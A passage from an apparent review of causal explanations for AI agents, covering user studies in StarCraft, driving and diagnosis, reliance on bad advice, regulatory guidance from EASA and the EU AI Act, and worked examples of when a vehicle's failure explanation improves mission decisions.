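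A sentence can describe how causes combine, but it leaves out everything else in the model. A replay shows where and when things happened, which would take many sentences to describe, but viewers can easily infer the wrong cause from it. Druce and colleagues mention an agent that simply attacked the nearest enemy. Participants attributed elaborate human motives to such behaviour, and one thought the AI would "go for the biggest guy".

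CAMEL's interface combined sentences with a replay, and highlighted the factors behind an action on a grid over the game. This makes it easier to connect "the number of enemies in the top half" with what is on the screen. The team did not test the parts separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Röber and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive explanations as sentences, tables or pictures. Intervals kept their advantage after the researchers adjusted for format, but this result does not establish which format works best.

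### During the task or afterwards

The CAMEL team explained its agents in an after-action review, a session after a game in which users replay and question what the system did. The team considered the agents too complex to explain in real time, and the task was deliberately hard enough to divide a player's attention. The agents in its first StarCraft scenario had so many subtle behaviours to explain that even an hour of review was too short. A review lets users compare good and bad performances and think about the reasons, but they then have to remember what they learned.

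Röber and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a problem. Intervals improved people's price estimates while they could see the explanation and the AI's prediction. In the next part, people made their estimates without either and saw the explanation only after each answer, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Because the AI's prediction was also missing, the lack of an explanation may not fully account for the change. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people also received explanations only after answering, and counterfactuals had a small advantage that did not differ detectably between the parts with and without explanations.

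Neither experiment gave one group an explanation during a task and another group the same explanation afterwards. A system can also explain both during and after a task. A player who has learned about the planted failure in a review after one game needs only a short warning when the conditions for it arise in the next. Without the review, the player might find the same warning absurd and ignore it.

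## Do causal explanations help people predict and use a system?

A player who has learned why an agent fails should be able to predict when it will fail next and keep it out of that situation. Researchers have to test whether people can do this after seeing a causal explanation, because people often like explanations that teach them little. Four of the methods described earlier have user studies.

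| Method | Participants | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | 120 online workers | No explanation, simpler explanations, more detailed ones | Predicting the agent's next action, scored out of 16 | 10.90, against 8.53, 8.97 and 10.20 |
| CausalXRL | 8 experienced players | SHAP values and a view of earlier moments | Predicting what happens next in a game | 8 of 8 correct, against 4 of 8 |
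| CEMA | 200 online volunteers | Explanations written by people | Ratings of explanations, and trust | Ratings at least as high; trust slightly higher after reading explanations |
| CAMEL in StarCraft | Players with 50–100 hours of experience | The same players before the explanations | Game scores, and when players used the AI | Both improved |

Only the study of action influence models compared predictions made by people who were given explanations with those of a separate group who weren't, and only the CAMEL study let people use the system.

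### Predicting what an agent will do

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and divided them into four equal groups. Participants watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three of the groups could ask why the agent took one action or why it didn't take another, and the fourth got no explanations. One group got answers from the action influence model, each with a sentence and the relevant part of the causal graph. Another got a more detailed version of the graph. The third got simpler explanations, which said only that an action was likely to increase a certain variable.

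Everyone then watched eight more clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned nothing. The group with causal explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with simpler ones (p = 0.034). The group without explanations averaged 8.53, little more than the 8 points they would have scored by always answering "I don't know". When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages were 10.90 with causal explanations and 8.47 without, or about 5.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight.

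Participants had already seen the relevant causal chain for four of the clips and had to combine chains from different examples for the other four. They did only slightly worse on the new combinations, which suggests that they weren't just remembering particular explanations. The group with more detailed graphs scored 10.20, which was not significantly different from any other group's score, although 30 people per group are too few to detect small differences.

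Participants with causal explanations predicted better but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. Their trust did not rise significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case a good explanation shouldn't have raised trust.

This is good evidence that causal explanations can help people predict ordinary play, although explanations of what actions lead to would probably help less in predicting failures.

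The result for CausalXRL is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people who had each played strategy games for over seven years. For each question, participants saw one moment of a MicroRTS game and chose from several descriptions of what would happen a few steps later. They answered one question with the causal graph for that moment, and a different question with SHAP values and the option to look back at earlier moments.

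All eight people answered correctly with the graph, and four did with SHAP. If each person answered one question per condition, four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse. If the two aids were equally good, all four differences would favor the same aid one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory for this reason. They also didn't test people without an aid, so the SHAP values may have misled people, and the graph may have helped less than the scores suggest.

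### Ratings and trust

Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to watch animated traffic scenes and explain in their own words what an autonomous vehicle did. For each of four scenes, they mixed 25 highly rated human explanations with five from CEMA. Another 200 people each rated ten of these 30, drawn at random, on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher than the human ones on average, a difference that Gyevnar and colleagues report as not significant. When nothing identified which explanations were CEMA's, CEMA's scored 0.22 points higher, which was significant.

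The software's explanations matched the best of many human ones, which is a respectable result. But the people who wrote the human explanations were guessing at the vehicle's reasons from a video, so an explanation could be as convincing as theirs and still be wrong about the vehicle. The raters also never had to predict what the vehicle would do or decide when to use it. The study therefore doesn't rule out the result of the Amidar interface study, where participants liked the explanations but hardly predicted any better.

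Gyevnar and colleagues measured trust by giving half of the raters a questionnaire before they saw any explanations and the other half the same questionnaire afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. On average, only about 1.7 (10 × 5/30) of the ten explanations a person read for each scene came from CEMA, so the rise may be mostly due to the human explanations, although CEMA's explanations are described in the paper's abstract as having a positive effect on trust. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted autonomous vehicles more, but this may be because they already liked such vehicles.

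### Deciding when to use an agent

In CAMEL's StarCraft study, each participant played in three stages. They defended the base alone, then with an AI helper that nobody had explained, and finally with the helper again, once they had seen CAMEL's explanations in an after-action review. Druce and colleagues had built failures into the AI so that it did badly in about a third of the enemy waves. Certain combinations of the units' position, health or number made the AI's marines stop attacking and walk towards the enemy.

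Participants scored higher after the explanations. They also used the AI more selectively, handing over their marines when it would do well and keeping control when it would do badly. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that scores or mental models had improved significantly before the explanations.

Participants also lured enemies out of the corner that triggered a failure, so that the AI would work. To illustrate the benefit with invented figures, suppose a player scores 240 points per wave with a working AI, 180 without the AI and 120 with a failing one, and the AI fails in a third of waves. A player who never uses the AI averages 180 points, and one who always uses it averages 200. A player who uses it only when it works averages 220, and a reliable warning light would be enough for that. A player who prevents every failure averages 240, but has to know what causes the failures.

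The study's main weakness is that the explanations always came last. By then, participants had also practiced more and gone through replays with an experimenter, so practice is a possible confounder. The stage without explanations shows that access to the AI wasn't enough, but not how much participants would have learned from more play and an equally long review without explanations. A control group that got such a review would settle this.

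The size of the gains is also hard to judge. Druce and colleagues present them in charts, give no participant numbers or test statistics in the text, and refer readers elsewhere for the full findings. Charles River Analytics, which has an interest in a good result, says on its page that the evaluation "supported all major hypotheses", including better mental models, better use of the AI and higher scores, but gives no figures.

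There is some evidence that the explanations themselves were accurate. According to XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a description of the software, the team trained the causal model on several hundred games, and it was over 99% accurate on data held back from training. As the maze example showed, such accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model's counterfactuals are right. However, players could check the explanations by luring an enemy away and seeing whether the AI kept attacking.

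### Wrong mental models

Many participants in the CAMEL study already had ideas about how the AI worked. They were used to the computer opponents in commercial games, which developers tune to perform well, or at least as players expect, in nearly all situations. After seeing the study's AI fail a few times, some participants declared that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it again, although it did badly in only about a third of the waves.

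Others explained its behaviour by human feelings. They said that it got overwhelmed, or that it was "scared of the big enemies".

People can hold on to such ideas because they often lead to the right prediction. If the biggest enemy is also the nearest, an AI that attacks the nearest enemy behaves just like one that attacks the biggest. To tell the two apart, a player needs to see a wave in which a small enemy is close and a big one is far away. A player who knows that the AI attacks the nearest enemy can steer it by letting a particular enemy come closer.

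The participants who said that correct explanations "made no sense" had understood them. They needed a reason to accept that a machine could fail in a way no person would, so clearer wording would not have helped.

The team's pilot tests had shown that telling participants what to expect from the AI was critical, but wrong ideas persisted even afterwards. Guided practice worked better. An experimenter introduced each part of the interface and led participants through a tutorial. Participants read explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning several times before exploring the rest on their own. They also compared clear examples of good and bad behaviour, explained in the game's own terms.

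Druce and colleagues credit the contrasting examples and the consistent explanations with correcting participants' ideas. They didn't test the steps separately, so nobody knows whether the software would work as well without an experimenter. They also suggest that a simple, consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is harder to understand. A unit leader choosing between two vehicles might be better off with the one whose failures are easier to learn, even if it completes slightly fewer tasks on its own.

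### Explanations and bad advice

Far more people have taken part in studies of other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted features, similar examples and single counterfactuals. In these studies, the explanation usually comes with advice from an AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed options. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, people who got explanations with the advice did only slightly better than people who got the advice alone.

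The type of explanation made no significant difference, so the meta-analysis doesn't support the idea that counterfactuals work better than highlights or examples. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, which is a reason to be cautious about small studies with favourable results, including those of causal explanations.

Single experiments can still favour one type of explanation. In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people decided on eight loan applications, with or without an AI's advice and one of four types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, although participants found them less understandable. Counterfactual explanations also made people rely on the AI more when it was right. Explanations that highlighted features didn't improve accuracy.

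Relying more on an AI is harmful when the AI is wrong. Cau and Spano cite a study of income predictions in which explanations that highlighted features tended to increase agreement with wrong advice. They also cite a stock trading study in which people followed an AI's confident but mistaken advice more often when it came with similar examples than when it came with features or rules. Explanations may have this effect because they make the advice seem well considered, even if the person can't check it.

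People may be able to learn when to believe an explanation if they find out afterwards whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies to test this idea. They measured how well a person and an AI do together, compared with whichever does better alone:

g ≈ (joint performance − better performance alone) / standard deviation

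In studies that gave explanations but no feedback on the right answers, g was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies that gave both, g was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered in studies without explanations.

A negative value means that people would have done better to follow the AI every time, not that the explanations did harm. If people are right 70% of the time alone, the AI 80% and the two together 77%, g is negative even though the AI has made the people more accurate. The evidence on feedback is also indirect. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any, and none of them compared people with and without it, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

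CAMEL's participants had both explanations and feedback, because they could see how each wave ended. They also learned when the AI fails, while an explanation of a single piece of advice usually gives reasons to accept it. Both differences may help explain why CAMEL reported clear gains when most explanations add little. Berger and colleagues cite one other study of this kind, by Rieger and colleagues (2025). According to its title, explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task.

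People still accept some bad advice even when they get feedback. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with doctors who diagnosed invented patients with help from a simulated AI. Each doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's choice and could then switch. After each of 30 cases, the doctor learned the right answer and rated how much they trusted the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

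Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give arguments for its advice when users' trust was low and against it when their trust was high. In experiments with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause also made them accept bad advice less often, so some of the counterarguments' benefit may have come from slowing people down. The approach requires knowing how much a user trusts the AI at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate this accurately from users' behaviour alone, so users would have to keep reporting it.

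### From games to trained operators

None of the four studies of causal explanations tested people using a system in their own work. Trained operators know their task better than online volunteers do, but that may not help them understand an AI. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between people's experience of StarCraft and how well they predicted what the agent would do. In the CAMEL study, some of the participants' wrong ideas came from their experience of games. An operator used to conventional autopilots may also expect a learned controller to fail in familiar ways. The doctors' acceptance of wrong diagnoses suggests that professionals, too, need help judging when to rely on a system, although their mistakes put no real patients at risk.

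A bigger difference is how often the system fails. Failures occurred in a third of CAMEL's waves, so participants had less than a 2% chance of seeing ten waves in a row without one. If a vehicle fails in 2% of its tasks, a unit has a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 30 tasks. The unit can then learn little from experience and needs explanations more, but it also has fewer chances to check them. Real failures may also have several interacting causes, while each planted failure followed an exact rule.

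Some operational users don't get feedback. The small-unit leader will usually find out whether the vehicle completed its task, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a report was right. If Berger and colleagues are correct about feedback, explanations are riskier for the analyst. Exercises that use old cases with known answers could provide some of that feedback.

Military units also have advantages over volunteers. They can train for days, and they have strong reasons to learn in which situations a system fails. Instructors could easily provide the kind of guided review used in CAMEL, which would plausibly correct operators' wrong ideas as well, but gains measured in a game are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be.

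Safety drivers, who supervise self-driving cars on the road, are closer to operational users than most participants in these studies. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) proposes measuring how well a safety driver predicts when the car will brake for no reason. It cites a 2026 *Nature* paper that, according to its title, found that explainable deep learning improved people's mental models of self-driving cars.

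### Simulated participants

Trained operators are hard to recruit for experiments, so it would be useful to test explanations on language models first. Kenny and colleagues adapted five studies with human participants for 14 language models that also accept images. They compared how the explanations ranked in the models' results with how they ranked in people's results. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order.

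This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct order, so a model that guessed at random would reach 0.5 half the time in those studies.

In a test based on Warren and colleagues' drinking app, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, with counterfactuals first, "because" sentences second and descriptions last. Guessing would produce two or three matches. But in the human experiment, only the difference between counterfactuals and descriptions was significant, so the human order is itself uncertain.

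A model can misjudge how well people will do and still put two explanations in the right order. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with the two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ the model's errors in reproducing them. The order is certain to be right if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Suppose a model simulated the participants in Madumal and colleagues' study, and its errors in predicting their scores differed by one point between explanations. It would still rank causal explanations above no explanation, because those scores were 2.4 points apart. But it could wrongly rank the detailed graphs above the standard ones, because those scores were only 0.7 points apart. Simulated participants are therefore least reliable for choosing between similar explanations, which is the choice designers most often face when improving an interface.

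Newer models weren't always better substitutes for human participants. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the human order exactly in the tests of teaching and reliance, but its correlation with the human order was −0.5 in a test where participants used explanations to improve a model.

None of the five studies involved real-time control or an agent that people came to know over many rounds. Language models may also lack the ideas that caused trouble in the CAMEL study. A model told that the AI fails when the number of marines is odd might accept it, which would make the explanation seem to work better than it does for people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulations to complement tests on people, not replace them. A team could use simulations to discard plainly confusing explanations, but it would still have to watch real players to discover that some think the AI is scared.

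## What must a causal explanation show before a mission relies on it?

An explanation that helps people predict a game may be wrong about a vehicle in the field, so a unit needs to know what evidence to ask for before relying on the explanation. Regulators have begun to ask that users be given information they can understand, which is not the same as asking for a causal model.

### What rules and guidance ask for

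In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning as guidance for companies that will seek approval for AI systems. The paper separates the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need while they work. A system that recommends where to divert a flight needs special explanation because the crew has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, but a system that only improves an existing display does not.

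EASA wants these explanations to be clear, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. An explanation is relevant if it lets users judge whether the system's decision was appropriate. It might cover the system's goal, the context of its training, the sources of its data or the logic of its reasoning. EASA gives a causal relationship as one example of such logic, but a list of steps with the weight of each factor would also qualify.

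EASA's guidance describes how a company could make explanations clear, relevant, suitably detailed and timely, but its only sentence on validity asks the company to ensure it. Its methods for explaining image networks include saliency maps, which it says may also serve for explanations to users. The Breakout and Amidar experiments showed how easily such maps can mislead. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects it to change.

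Binding aviation rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article from Halldale, reports that these specifications cover explainability and that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

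The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems in any field. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to give the organisations that use a system clear instructions, including its expected accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that affect that accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps people interpret the output. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. A provider could probably meet much of this with accuracy figures for different conditions, clear operating limits and a stop button.

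Lawmakers have postponed these duties. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's credit, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products under Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it may help a loan officer but not the small-unit leader.

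The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including traceability. Under this principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it is developed and operated, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Good records and training could satisfy this principle without a causal model.

### What the explanation has to get right

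A leader uses an explanation to predict whether the vehicle will succeed in the conditions ahead, and what would change that. The requirements below follow from the ways such a prediction can fail. The more a decision depends on the explanation, the more strictly they apply. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, similarly says that AI tools may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs. An analyst who checks every lead against other sources can therefore accept a weaker explanation than a leader who has no second source.

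The leader must first be able to observe the variables. "It fails when the battery cells drop below 5 degrees" is useless to someone who can't read their temperature. To test this, an evaluator can put operators in realistic situations, ask them for the value of each variable, and compare their answers with instrument readings. If operators disagree about whether visibility is "poor", the explanation needs another variable or the vehicle needs a gauge.

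The stated effects must also hold under interventions that were not used to fit the causal model. Suppose a unit tests the vehicle in winter, when every night is cold and every day is mild, and the vehicle succeeds in 95% of daytime missions and 40% of night missions. In one causal model, darkness lowers the success rate at night, and in another, cold does. Both models predict the results equally well, and testing them on held-out winter missions won't show which is right.

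Ten missions on warm nights would probably show whether cold or darkness causes the failures. If cold is the cause, about nine or ten should succeed, and if darkness is the cause, about four. The chance of eight or more successes is about 99% if cold is the cause and 1% if darkness is. If the unit can't wait for summer, it could chill the vehicle before daytime missions. Evaluators should therefore hold back whole kinds of intervention for testing, as well as a random share of the data.

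An explanation of a single decision needs its own check, which an engineer can do by replaying the mission in a simulator with the same chance events. If the vehicle turned back with 30% of its battery left, and the explanation is that it would have continued above 34%, then it should continue in a replay at 36% and still turn back at 32%. Testing only 36% would miss an explanation that puts the threshold too high. If the real threshold is 31%, the vehicle also continues at 36%, but a leader who believes the explanation will keep it back unnecessarily at 32%.

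The leader also needs to know how uncertain the figures are. Four successes in ten cold missions give a rate of 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%. With forty successes in a hundred, the interval narrows to between 30% and 50%. If soldiers succeed 75% of the time, they are a safe choice over the vehicle based on the hundred missions, but only just based on the ten, because 75% is barely above that interval. Evaluators can check the stated uncertainty against new trials. If a model gives 90% ranges for the results of 20 new interventions, about 18 of the results should fall inside their ranges.

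Finally, it should be clear whether the explanation describes the system's internal computation or is a surrogate, because the two need different evidence. Evaluators can test a surrogate on the system's behaviour alone. To test a claim about an internal step, they must intervene on that step inside the network, and even then several conflicting accounts may pass. The small-unit leader usually does not need an internal account. But if a manufacturer argues that the vehicle will cope with a new kind of terrain because of how it recognises obstacles, the leader is relying on a claim about its internals, and behaviour on familiar terrain is not enough to support that claim.

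### When the explanation stops applying

Every explanation must state its limits, including the conditions the system was trained in. In its guidance, EASA asks for systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the range and the distribution for which their performance is guaranteed. Checking only the range would miss a snowy night if a vehicle had trained in snow by day and on clear nights, because each variable is within its range but the combination is new. An evaluator can test how often the monitor flags such combinations and how often it raises false alarms in ordinary conditions. Measures based on the network's own features may miss some unfamiliar cases, as with the distance measure in the Amidar interface.

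An explanation can be reliable in fewer conditions than the system it explains. A vehicle may have trained in rain and drive well in it, while engineers tested the causal model only in dry weather. In rain, the leader could still use the vehicle but should not trust the explanation of when it fails. Showing the explanation in untested conditions is likely to mislead, so evaluators should check that the display hides it then.

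An explanation should include known failure conditions even if the user never asks about them. EASA wants users to be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the problem, and to learn in training what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. Evaluators can test whether a method finds failures by planting some, as the CAMEL team did, and keeping them secret from the people who build the explanation. A separate team can then look for failures outside the listed conditions. Finding none gives only limited reassurance, because a vehicle that fails in 5% of such missions still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 60 in a row. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence takes about 300 consecutive successes.

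An update can make a good explanation false. A retrained vehicle might succeed as often as the old one overall but fail in dust instead of cold. Article 13 requires instructions to list the changes that the provider planned when the system was first assessed, but that list doesn't show whether the old explanation is still true. The provider has to repeat the intervention tests on the new version and withdraw the explanation until it passes. If the provider keeps the original tests, repeating them takes much less work than fitting a new causal model after every update.

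The explanation must also be usable in the time available. In EASA's example of an AI that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew needs to know before it does so because lowering the undercarriage affects how the aircraft performs. But in an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time. Users can draw on what they learned in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability", and get the details afterwards.

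In his DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reports that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can make users perform worse. The finding comes from studies with 12,700 participants in all, but the slides don't give the size of the effect. The appropriate test is to time operators while they do their other duties and score their decisions, not their opinion of the display. If they have ten seconds to decide and need thirty to read the explanation, most of it belongs in training, and only a short warning should appear during the mission.

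### What a true explanation is worth

An explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves the user's choices. Suppose cold is the real cause of a vehicle's failures. Of 300 missions, 200 take place in mild weather, where the vehicle succeeds 95% of the time, and 100 take place in the cold, where it succeeds 40% of the time. Soldiers succeed 75% of the time in either condition.

| How the leader chooses | Successes in 300 missions | Rate |
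|---|---|---|
| Always sends the vehicle | 190 + 40 = 230 | 76.7% |
| Never sends the vehicle | 150 + 75 = 225 | 75.0% |
| Sends it only in mild weather | 190 + 75 = 265 | 88.3% |
| Does the same, but misjudges the weather one time in five | 182 + 68 = 250 | 83.3% |

Always sending the vehicle is hardly better than never sending it. A leader who knows that cold is the problem and always recognises it succeeds in 35 more missions than one who always sends the vehicle. All 35 come from the cold missions, where soldiers succeed 75 times and the vehicle 40. This fits Turek's report that explanations help more when an AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.

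The last row shows why the leader must be able to observe the variables. Misjudging mild weather as cold costs 20 percentage points, because soldiers replace a better vehicle. Misjudging cold as mild costs 35. If e is the share of missions in which the leader misjudges the weather, and it is the same in both kinds of weather, then

loss = e × (2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 35) = 25e percentage points

success rate = 88.3% − 25e

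With e = 0.2, the loss is 5 points. Using the explanation is better than always sending the vehicle until e reaches about 0.47, which is close to guessing. So even a roughly applied explanation is worth having here, as long as the cause it gives is correct.

A leader who is unsure about the weather can still make a good choice. The vehicle is the better option if the chance of mild weather is above 64%, because at that point its expected success rate is 0.64 × 95% + 0.36 × 40%, or about 75%. Without a forecast, the chance is 67%, so sending the vehicle is only slightly better. A forecast that lowers the chance to 60% should change the decision, even though mild weather is still more likely than cold.

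These calculations count every failure equally. If soldiers might die on a failed mission and the vehicle can be replaced, a leader could reasonably send the vehicle into the cold despite its lower success rate.

### What a false explanation costs

Now suppose that the explanation blames darkness. In the winter trials, darkness and cold always coincide, so the leader who keeps the vehicle back at night succeeds in 88.3% of missions and has every reason to believe the explanation. The unit then moves to a region where a third of missions are still at night and a third in the cold, but the two are unrelated. The leader now sends the vehicle on 200 missions that are no milder than average, and soldiers on the other 100:

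200 × 76.7% + 100 × 75% ≈ 228 successes, or 76.1%

This is slightly worse than always sending the vehicle. The explanation is now worthless, but a unit that compares its results with those of units that always send the vehicle will see almost no difference. The unit loses the 37 missions that a correct explanation would have saved. A direct test, such as the ten missions on warm nights, would reveal the mistake far sooner than the unit's overall results would.

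An explanation that gets the effect backwards is much worse. A leader who believes the vehicle works best in the cold will send it on the 100 cold missions and soldiers on the 200 mild ones. That gives 40 + 150 = 190 successes, or 63.3%, well below the rate for ignoring the vehicle. This error is easier to notice, because the vehicle fails on most of the missions it is sent on.

### When a warning light would do

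A light that comes on in the cold would give the leader the same 88.3% success rate as a correct explanation. If the light were wrong one time in five, the rate would be 83.3%, the same as for a leader who misjudges the weather that often. Explaining the cause adds nothing to the success rate when the failure condition is known, a sensor can detect it before the mission, and the leader can only choose between the vehicle and soldiers. The monitors in EASA's guidance work much like this light.

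Someone still has to know the cause to build the right light. A light controlled by the clock instead of a thermometer would have passed the winter trials and then failed in the new region. In such cases, the causal model is most useful to the engineers who design the light and the testers who check it.

Knowing the cause helps the leader when it suggests something to do. If keeping the battery in a heated shelter until departure restored the vehicle's normal performance in half of the cold missions, the total would rise to 275, or 91.7%. A light labelled "battery too cold" might be enough to suggest this, but one labelled "do not use" would not. Knowing the cause could also help the leader notice that a light has become unreliable, for instance after engineers fit a battery that tolerates cold.

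### A simpler system that needs less explaining

Druce and colleagues suggest that choosing a simpler vehicle, whose limits are easier to learn, can also reduce misjudgements, but they did not compare two such systems.

Extending the constructed case shows when this would help. A simpler vehicle succeeds in 90% of mild missions instead of 95%, and still in 40% of cold ones, but its limit is so obvious that users never misjudge it and don't rely on the vehicle in the cold. Then 180 mild missions and 75 cold ones succeed, for a total of 255, or 85.0%. The more capable vehicle gets 83.3% when its leader misjudges the weather one time in five, but it does better than the simpler one if a good explanation brings that error rate below about 13%. A vehicle that succeeded 84% of the time in all conditions would also beat the more capable one at the one-in-five error rate, and its leader would not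 have to judge the weather.

How much performance a unit must give up for simplicity depends on the task. Turek's slides include a chart of the trade-off between performance and explainability, but it is labelled "notional", so it illustrates an assumption rather than a measurement. Short lists of readable rules might be a realistic substitute for a deep network in deciding when a vehicle should turn back, but not in recognising pedestrians in photographs. EASA reports that high safety standards are already pushing some aviation companies towards AI based on explicit knowledge.

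A designer can also make a complex system easier to explain from the start. For future work, Druce and colleagues suggest giving the system inputs that people understand instead of raw pixels, penalising it during training for being hard to explain, or changing its architecture.

Causal tests are necessary even when a vehicle follows a simple rule. If a vehicle turns back whenever its battery falls below 34%, operators can learn the rule in a minute, but they still need to know what drains the battery. People can also misread simple behaviour, as some of CAMEL's participants did. A fair comparison between two vehicles would therefore test each with the operators who will use it, because a vehicle's success rate doesn't count operators' mistakes.
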